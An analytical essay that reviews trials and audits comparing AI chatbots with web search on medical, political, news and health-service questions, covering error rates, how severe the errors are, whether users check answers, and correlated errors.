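People using an AI model can be much less accurate than the model is on its own, as Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial of 1,298 UK adults found. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors and first gave the scenarios directly to three models. The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group, which chose its own sources.

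One scenario involved bleeding around the brain. A participant told the model about a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and it correctly told them to go to the hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a darkened room. A doctor who heard only "terrible" would probably have asked how this headache compared with earlier ones.

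Sumant Ranji, who directs a center for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, blames both the users and the models. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he writes that users left out information or misread the answers, and that the models put too much weight on single terms and gave inconsistent answers for similar symptoms.

OpenAI responded in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that the models behind ChatGPT are now significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which it has phased out. That is probably true, but more medical knowledge would solve only part of the problem. Given the full facts, the old models already named the condition about 95% of the time. They needed to get those facts from people who didn't know which ones mattered. They had more room to improve on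 the choice of action, which they got wrong nearly half the time even with the full facts.

Newer systems can still get that choice wrong. Ranji describes a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a newly released version for medical questions, advised waiting a day or two in more than half of the emergency cases. The researchers entered the written cases themselves, so the result doesn't show what patients would have done with that advice or with advice from another source.

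Ethan Goh, who studies medical AI at Stanford, told The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. This could help or hurt, because a person with a real headache knows how bad it is but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

### Learning about politics

In the best-known trial on political questions, people ended up almost equally well informed whether they used AI or search. Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents for the trial, separately from their voter survey. They randomly assigned each participant two of four topics to research (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) and either internet search or a chatbot to use. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that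 studies the risks of advanced AI, and one works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Each topic had 16 statements, half true and half false. One true statement was that more than 750,000 migrants arrived in the UK in 2023, and one false one was that the prison population had tripled in ten years. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after their research, including on topics they hadn't looked into.

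Both groups became slightly better informed. Average agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points in the AI group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 and 0.10. These are small changes for nearly 20 minutes of research. The difference between the tools is smaller in the team's statistical model, which also accounts for the topics people didn't research. The model estimates that doing research changed the odds of a higher rating by about 30% (0.26 on a log-odds scale), and that the difference between AI and search was only about 2% (0.02), in AI's favor.

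The pattern was similar for all three chatbots. AI users finished slightly sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8. The team also detected no difference in how the tools affected people's political opinions or their trust in politicians, the media and experts. Doing research moved people toward progressive views by about the same amount whichever tool they used.

In follow-up trials with another 1,711 people, the team tried to make GPT-4o a worse influence. They gave one version the user's existing views and told it to be as sycophantic as possible, and they told another to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither had a detectably different effect on beliefs from ordinary GPT-4o. But the arguing version was told to use only accurate information, so the trial can't show how a chatbot that lies would affect beliefs.

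Some answers in the team's key are doubtful. The key counts the statement that renewables provide half of the UK's energy as true, but that figure is about right for electricity and much too high for energy as a whole. It counts the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates as false, although some have claimed that. Someone who looked these up carefully would seem to have become less well informed. Mistakes in the key don't obviously favor either tool, but they hide some of what both groups learned, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

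The tools have also changed since the trial. Its search group worked without AI summaries, and its chatbots couldn't search the web. People now seldom use either tool in that form. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### Testing "as effectively as"

The paper's title states that AI increases political knowledge "as effectively as" internet search. Finding no clear difference doesn't establish this, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real difference. To show that two tools are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, a range called the region of practical equivalence. They then calculate an interval of plausible values for the true difference, and the tools count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside that region.

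Luettgau and colleagues treated differences between AI and search of −0.05 to 0.05 as negligible. Their 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so AI could have been more than negligibly worse than search, more than negligibly better, or about the same.

| Interval for AI minus search | What it means if the region is ±0.05 |
|---|---|
| −0.03 to 0.04 (invented) | Equivalent |
| −0.09 to 0.13 (the UK trial) | Undecided |
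| −0.03 to 0.13 (invented) | AI isn't meaningfully worse, and may be better |
| 0.07 to 0.15 (invented) | AI is better |
| −0.20 to −0.08 (invented) | AI is worse |

The team misinterpreted the equivalence test. They cite the fact that the interval "fully encloses" the equivalence region as support for their finding of no difference, but the test requires the interval to fall inside the region. By their reasoning, a trial with ten participants and a very wide interval would be strong evidence of equivalence.

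The interval is wide compared with how much people learned. At its lower end, AI users would have learned less than search users by about a third of the average effect of doing research. At its upper end, they would have learned more by about half of that effect. So the trial is good evidence against the fear that chatbots would misinform people about politics while search informed them, but weak evidence that the tools are equally good.

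Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many participants. To fit inside the region with the estimate still at 0.02, the interval could extend no more than 0.03 to either side, instead of 0.11. That would take about 13 times as many people, or some 15,000. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, the team would have needed about 5,500. They did not formally calculate a sample size beforehand, and chose one similar to those in related studies.

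They also supported their conclusion by noting that a statistical model without terms for AI or search fit the data just as well as one with them. This is a fair reason to prefer the simpler model, but a difference only slightly larger than 0.05 would also have been hard to detect from the fit.

### How many people a trial needs

Someone deciding whether to offer an AI model may not need to know that it is equivalent to search, only that it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test checks this. Researchers set a margin in advance, and the AI passes if even the worst value in the interval is within it. With a margin of 0.10, the UK trial would have passed, because its worst value was −0.09. But 0.10 is nearly 40% of the effect of doing research at all, so a pass with that margin wouldn't mean much. (Small permitted losses can also add up if each new system only has to come close to the one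 before.)

When the outcome is the share of people who end up with a wrong answer, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*m* − *d*)²

Here *p*₁ is the true error rate among AI users, *p*₂ is the true error rate among users of the comparison source, *d* is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and *m* is the margin. The value of *z*₁ depends on the chance the researchers will accept of passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and it is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance. The value of *z*₂ depends on the chance they want of passing a system that should pass, and it is 1.28 for a 90% chance.

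Suppose 20% of people end up wrong with either tool, and the researchers choose a margin of 5 percentage points. Then *n* is (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.05², or about 1,345 people in each group.

| Wrong with AI | Wrong with search | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10 points | 337 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points | 1,345 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 points | 8,406 |
| 22% | 20% | 5 points | 3,872 |
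| 18% | 20% | 5 points | 660 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. A system that is truly a little better than search will pass much more easily than one that is a little worse, even if both are within the margin. The formula assumes that each person answers one question. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because a person who gets one question wrong is more likely to get others wrong too.

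Many trials are far smaller than this. The Australian trial that compared Microsoft's Copilot with Google had roughly 48 people in each group. At that size, with error rates of 20%, researchers would need a margin of about 26 percentage points to have the same chance of passing an equally good system.

### Finding health services

Simmich and colleagues gave 97 adults in Queensland five stories about people in rural and regional areas who needed health services. One was about Hamid, who uses a wheelchair after a car crash and wants to claim a travel allowance. Participants had to list the eligibility criteria and find a phone number he could call despite his limited English. Across eight tasks, the 47 people who used Copilot scored 68.2% on average, and the 50 who used Google scored 65.9%. Scores varied much more between tasks than between the two tools.

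| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that takes aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| List criteria for the mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Identify the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
| Find telehealth physiotherapy clinics (out of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Find nearby aged care providers (out of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Give a phone number for the mobility allowance | 64% | 79% |
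| Give the name and address of a mental health center | 53% | 69% |
| Give contact details for the travel subsidy agency | 40% | 50% |

Copilot's lead is clear only in the top two rows. Its users did worse on all three tasks that involved finding a phone number, an address or other contact details. Any one of those gaps could be due to chance, but together they suggest a weakness that a larger trial should test for.

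The scoring probably helped Copilot. Participants earned points for correct information and lost none for incorrect information, and those using Copilot gave longer answers, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65. Simmich and colleagues suspect that some people copied the AI's text, and pasting in a long list of criteria would earn a point for each correct one. So Copilot's large lead on the mobility allowance may partly reflect the length of the answers, and it doesn't show that participants believed or even read everything they submitted.

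In this trial, people using Copilot did better than Copilot did alone, the opposite of what happened in Oxford. When the researchers pasted the tasks straight into Copilot, it scored 58.2%, 10 points below the participants who used it. Perhaps people rephrased their questions or checked the linked pages. But the researchers ran each task only three times, two months earlier, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot in between. The tasks could also help explain the contrast with Oxford, because the Queensland participants had all the relevant facts on the screen and needed to find a service, whereas the Oxford participants had to work out which symptoms were important.

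### When the AI is wrong

An average can hide what happens on the questions an AI tends to get wrong. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around one such question. They asked 90 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, the best model OpenAI offered to outside developers in spring 2023.

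The first four tasks were easy for the AI. The last one involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because the AI often gave the car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. That mistake made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, four easy tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choice, 4Runner task | 47% | 93% |
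| Average time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The 3-point lead on the easy tasks could be chance, but the 46-point deficit on the 4Runner is much too large for that. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI chose the wrong vehicle without going back to check, and all 24 who got right answers chose the right one. Most of the people the AI misled after a single query had pasted the question in, while all 11 who made four or more queries got accurate answers. AI users rated their tool as reliable as search users rated theirs, so they seem not to have noticed the problem.

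Because people's choices followed the AI's answers so closely, which tool is better depends on how common the questions the AI tends to get wrong are. If all such questions went like the 4Runner task, AI users would make more wrong choices overall than users of the other tool once those questions exceeded about 6% of the total. This is a rough figure from a small experiment with an old model, but the same calculation applies to newer models.

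The researchers then tested a way to make people more careful, in an experiment with another 120 people, all using AI. Some saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw the rest in green. On the 4Runner task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors. The highlighting worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who began that task by asking for a full comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting followed up meaningfully, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none.

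This probably overstates how much highlighting would help in practice. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the 4Runner, so anyone who asked again was likely to get a right answer. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake, or assign a high probability to something false. Even with this help, more than 40% of people chose the wrong vehicle.

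### Who gains most

AI may help most where people would struggle with search. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 48 people judge whether claims from Chinese news were true. Twelve people came from each of four education levels: elementary school only, middle school, undergraduate and master's. Each was assigned to work alone, with the search engine Baidu, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Half of the 140 claims dated from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, and half from after.

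| Share judged correctly | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older claims, with Baidu | 68.7% | 76.3% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| Older claims, with GPT-4o | 79.3% | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Newer claims, with Baidu | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| Newer claims, with GPT-4o | 74.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |

GPT-4o's advantage over Baidu on older claims shrinks steadily as education rises, from 10.6 points in the least educated group to slightly below zero among master's students. On newer claims, the two are within about 2 points in every group. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4o consistently beat web search, but in their data it did not do so for master's students on older claims or undergraduates on newer ones.

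GPT-4o alone got 78% of the older claims and 71% of the newer ones right. The least educated participants did only slightly better with its help, so they seem to have mostly accepted its answers. The master's students scored 85.0% and 82.7%, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. Correcting a model's mistakes isn't always easy. In one case the paper describes, a language model confirmed an invented story about a butcher who killed 12 people in Jilin Province, and cited a police report that didn't exist.

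These numbers are suggestive at best, because an even split leaves only three people in each combination of education and tool, so one unusually well-informed person could move a figure by several points. The most consistent result is that GPT-4o with web access, the tool closest to a current chatbot, did best in all four groups on both sets of claims, beating Baidu by 2 to 12 points.

If the pattern for older claims is real, other trials may understate how much AI helps the general public, because their participants were unusually well educated. About 57% of participants in the UK political trials had been to university, as had most in the Queensland trial. The Queensland participants also rated their computer skills at around 8 out of 9. People like that can usually find what they need with either tool. But someone who accepts nearly all of a model's answers will also accept its mistakes,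 so the least educated may be harmed most when it is wrong.

### Right answers, shallower knowledge

A person can have true beliefs about a subject and still not know much about it. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 people, published as *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of them, people were randomly assigned to learn about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, from either a chatbot or ordinary Google links. They took as long as they wanted, then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

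Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that AI users felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice. Their advice was shorter, more generic and "less factual", which probably means that it contained fewer facts rather than more false ones. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found the AI users' advice less helpful and were less inclined to follow it.

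*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,979 people who could type only one query. Everyone got the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still produced thinner advice, which suggests that the difference isn't simply due to links exposing people to more varied information. People who used Google's AI Overview to learn about healthy living also produced thinner advice than people who used Google's ordinary results. Melumad's explanation is that people learn by reading several sources and fitting them together, and a summary does that work for them.

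Adding links to the summary didn't help. About 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only about one in four clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. This weakens the argument for AI answers that users can check the sources.

The experiments measured the advice people wrote and how much they felt they had learned, neither of which is a test of knowledge. Hedrih points out that participants got the same pay however good their advice was. Some AI users may have known as much as the others but put less effort into writing it down. Their advice would still be less useful to a friend who needed it, but more because they made less effort than because they knew less.

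A more recent trial found no such loss. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) predicted that chatbot users would produce fewer new arguments and weaker reasoning than search users. They had 194 people research a debated question, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users added 2.58. The two groups scored 2.82 and 2.85, respectively, on a four-point scale for the quality of their reasoning.

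The trial is too small to overturn the earlier result. Yu and colleagues planned to recruit enough people to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is fairly large, but ended up with slightly fewer. By their figures, chatbot users could plausibly have learned between 0.4 fewer and 0.8 more new arguments than search users. They used GPT-5 mini to count the arguments and grade the reasoning. It agreed closely with a person on samples of 20 responses, but neither checked whether the arguments were true.

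The two sets of results may also be consistent. AI users spent less time learning than search users in Melumad and Yun's experiments, but more in the trial of debated questions, about eight minutes compared with five and a half. If effort makes learning deep, as Melumad believes, a chatbot that holds people's attention for longer might not make their learning shallower.

Melumad doesn't object to asking a chatbot for a quick factual answer. Someone who wants a museum's opening year loses little by not reading around the subject, but someone who will have to judge unfamiliar claims later loses more. Caulfield's Dogon example is about this second kind of loss, which a true-or-false test wouldn't detect.

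## Whether equal error rates mean equal harm

An error rate counts a wrong opening year for a museum the same as a wrong dose for a child's medicine. It also doesn't reflect whether readers notice the error, who they are, or how many other people get the same wrong answer. A source with a lower error rate can therefore still do more harm.

### Severity

Suppose an AI model and a search engine answer the same 1,000 health questions. The model makes half as many errors, but a larger share of its errors are dangerous.

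| Invented case, 1,000 questions | AI model | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong answers that are dangerous | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 4 |
| Minor errors | 90 | 196 |

If each minor error counts as 1 and each dangerous one as *w*, the model's total harm is 90 + 10*w* and the search engine's is 196 + 4*w*, so the model does more harm when *w* is above about 17.7. The model is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a dangerous error is 10 times as bad as a minor one, but not for someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad.

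Nobody seems to have measured these shares for AI and search on the same questions from the public. The best evidence on severity comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do, using the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

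More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. A study that counts only false statements would miss most of these omissions.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American doctors each wrote plans for six cases, some with only conventional resources and some with GPT-5.4 also available. The scoring penalized severe errors more than mild ones, and the doctors scored higher when they could use the AI. This is evidence against the pattern in the invented case, at least for doctors. But the AI worked from medical records, and members of the public often leave out the symptom that matters, as the Oxford trial showed.

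For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of these conversations as high-risk. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions, and 8% to 12% for general health information. An average over all health questions would therefore understate the risk to people who are ill.

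The one-in-five figure is probably not the rate at which ChatGPT harms people. Each conversation got the rating of its worst message, so long conversations had more chances to fail, and no clinician confirmed the ratings. No one rated the websites, pharmacists or relatives these people might otherwise have consulted.

The researchers then gave the judge the health details that users had mentioned in earlier conversations, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice on fasting, for example, may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A web page on fasting wouldn't account for the ulcer either, so people may run into many of the same failures when they search, though not when they ask a doctor who knows them.

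### Checking

In February 2025, an AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses this case to argue that AI errors differ from human ones because they have no identifiable author or agenda, so people may be less likely to challenge them. Their fluent tone may invite trust too, though Shao admits that this still needs testing. The case also suggests that a summary can remove warning signs. Someone who opened the original story might have noticed the date or the joke.

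Few people open the original source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025.

| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

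The 1% is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the results pages in April, so some overviews may have differed from what people saw in March. The gaps in the other two rows remained after they adjusted for query wording and individual habits, but browsing records alone can't show that the overviews caused those gaps. Better evidence comes from a randomized field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users any more satisfied.

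People don't check much without AI either. On search pages with no AI overview, they clicked a result in only 15% of visits, and usually searched again or went to another site. But a person who clicks reads the source itself, while one who stops at an overview relies on a summary that may not match its sources.

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in overviews, or about one in nine, lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Because overviews make about 13 claims on average, 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

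The true rate may be lower. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them. On health, the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims, so overviews seem to match their sources more closely on a subject where mistakes can be especially dangerous.

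Readers can also protect themselves by not acting on what they read. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about the health advice they had found online in the past year. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes checking advice and following it are unrelated.

| Source | People who used it | Checked the advice | Followed the advice | Followed it unchecked (estimate) |
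|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% | 32% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% | 45% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% | 45% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% | 39% |

Chatbot users checked the advice least, but they also followed it least. By the rough estimate, people were more likely to follow an error unchecked if it came from a chatbot than from a search engine, but less likely than if it came from a forum. But checking and following are probably related, because people who check bad advice may decide not to follow it.

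Only 63 people had used chatbots, so their figures have margins of error of 10 to 12 points. The 30-point gap in checking between chatbots and search is too large to be chance, but the 3-point gap with forums could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users also had less reason to check, since 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. People's habits may well have changed since 2024, as chatbots have become more accurate and more familiar.

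### Who gets the errors

Two sources can have the same overall error rate but distribute their errors differently. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and 200 of the questions are in Hindi. If the first source is equally accurate in every language, it gets 20 of the Hindi questions wrong. If the second gets 40 of them wrong, Hindi speakers are twice as likely to get a wrong answer from it as from the first.

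Real chatbots show a gap of this kind. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day's questions came from that day's stories on six regional BBC News services. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the audit, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the error rate without the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, was still about 16% in Hindi, compared with 5% to 8% in the other languages.

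The models could read Hindi well, but they often failed to find the right article. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%.

That example also shows a weakness of the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the BBC article, even if another reputable source supported it. Some of these errors may therefore have been harmless. Part of the gap came from the BBC's Hindi service running more local stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language. Suzgun and colleagues also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a person in India would get.

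The audit had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether Hindi speakers would do better without AI. Someone who reads BBC Hindi every day would have had access to the right answers, but people who rely on a search engine may run into the same shortage of indexed Hindi pages that misled the chatbots.

People who start with a mistaken belief also get more wrong answers. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 English questions so that it assumed something false. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these.

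| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm here. Claude chose the right answer less than half the time but flagged the false premise in 78% of cases, which gives users a reason to check the answer. GPT-5 usually gave no warning. The errors also varied in severity. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure of 53% came from a different organization, so a user who got that answer would be misled only about its source.

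Chatbots did much better in NPR's test that summer, probably because fact-checkers had already answered many of the false stories it used. Nobody had debunked the errors in the BBC questions, because the researchers had only just created them. A question from someone who has mixed up two names is probably closer to the BBC questions. It isn't clear that a search engine would serve that person better, since nobody tested one with the same altered questions.

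### Shared sources

Chatbots that search the web rely on many of the same pages as people who search it themselves, so they can pick up the same errors. This is most likely where reliable pages are scarce, because unreliable ones fill the search results. Researchers who study search engines call this scarcity a "data void".

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether data voids explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard had reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was flooding the web with false stories to influence AI models. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts about such stories to four chatbots, repeating each prompt several times in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported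 the falsehood and 8% cited a Pravda site.

The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Only four used the sites to support a false claim. This fits the data-void explanation better than the idea that propaganda has spread throughout the models, but thirteen prompts are too few to settle which is right. A government can also create a data void by inventing a story nobody else has reported.

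Alyukov and colleagues didn't run the prompts through a search engine, but a person searching for the same obscure details would probably find the same Pravda pages. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' health tests support this, since search engines did badly on the questions that every model got wrong.

An error that the AI shares with search doesn't make the AI a worse choice than search, but it is harder to catch. The chatbot users who told Yun and Bickmore how they checked advice mostly named Google searches and medical websites. In the earlier invented example, the model was wrong on 150 questions and search on 200. If they share 50 errors, checking every AI answer against search would expose 100 of the model's mistakes. If they share all 150 and give the same wrong answers, checking would expose none and leave the person more confident in those answers.

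The overlap is far from complete, because chatbots don't always search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) tested several models on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Even when chatbots did search, at least 15% to 20% of their claims matched none of the pages they had retrieved, and these claims were the least accurate. A search has a good chance of exposing such errors, like the accusations in the Munich case, which appeared in none of the linked pages.

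### Repeated errors

Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same ten questions. If they all use one model that always gets the same question wrong, they receive 1,000 wrong answers, all to that question. If they each ask a different friend or forum, and each source is wrong 10% of the time at random, they also receive about 1,000 wrong answers, but these are spread over all ten questions.

The error rates are equal, but people can correct scattered errors by talking to each other. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, someone who compares three independent answers and goes with the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). When everyone has asked the same model, comparing answers doesn't help, and a false belief can look like common knowledge.

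Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models from all four companies they tested gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions.

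Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even stronger pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

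That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who said 50% for every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if neither was biased. A fair comparison would calculate the human figure the same way on the same questions.

Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward the models' estimates. But the forecasts also got closer to the truth, which could explain most of that movement, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had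 little reason to copy the models. Whether repeated AI errors spread among ordinary users is still unknown.

AI errors also differ less from search errors than from the scattered errors of friends or doctors, because everyone who types the same query into Google sees much the same pages. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most common websites on the first page of results supplied 47% of its links, while the five that AI Overviews cited most supplied only 20% of their citations. About half of the first-page links went to social platforms, where many different people post, but search can still show the same error to many people.

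A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. When Alyukov and colleagues gave Gemini the same prompt several times, its answers differed in 17% of comparisons on whether they supported the falsehood, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three chatbots. Different chatbots also draw on different websites. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the top sources in ChatGPT's search results but absent from Claude's.

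A repeated error can also be easier to fix. Once Google corrects an overview, everyone who searches afterward can get the right answer, whereas a thousand false forum posts must each be corrected separately. That only helps if the company acts quickly, which Google failed to do in the Munich case.

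## How a weak comparison can excuse harmful errors

How accurate an AI model looks in a comparison depends heavily on the source it is compared with, and the company that made the model often chooses that source. Almost any error rate can look acceptable if the other source is inaccurate enough.

### A company's own older product

In May 2024, soon after Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, people shared examples of the feature answering a question about how many rocks to eat and suggesting glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google replied in a blog post that its tests found overviews "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, its older direct answers copied from web pages. 9to5Google's *Google explains AI Overviews’ viral mistakes and updates, defends accuracy* pointed out that the company shared no data to support this claim.

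Without data, readers can't tell whether overviews and snippets were both wrong 2% of the time or 20%, or whether Google tested them on the same questions. Google designed overviews for more complex questions, so they may often appear where a snippet would not have. In the baby-care audit by Hu, Baumann and colleagues a year later, overviews appeared for 84% of queries and snippets for 33%. If each were wrong in 10% of its appearances, 1,000 such searches would produce 84 wrong overviews and 33 wrong snippets. Google could truthfully call the two equally accurate even though overviews gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

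Google explained that very few websites discuss the question behind the rocks answer, and that the overview linked to a satirical article republished on a geological software company's site. A featured snippet might well have quoted the same page, in which case the overview didn't add an error. The advice was still absurd, and Google didn't defend it. The company limited the use of satire and potentially misleading forum posts in overviews. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies, which cover harmful and obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but most wrong answers probably don't break those policies.

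Engineers need to compare a new product with the old one when deciding whether to replace it, but the comparison means little to the public if the old product was bad. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most testers rated about half of the chatbots' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 told Californians that they could vote by text message, which is illegal everywhere in the United States. A current chatbot should easily do better than that, but voters don't have to choose between it and Llama 2.

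### When a good source is close at hand

The obvious alternative to asking a chatbot how to vote is asking the office that runs the election. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 on 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. Of the answers in English, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in other ways. A further 16% had the main point right but were unclear or left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline or another way to prove identity. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

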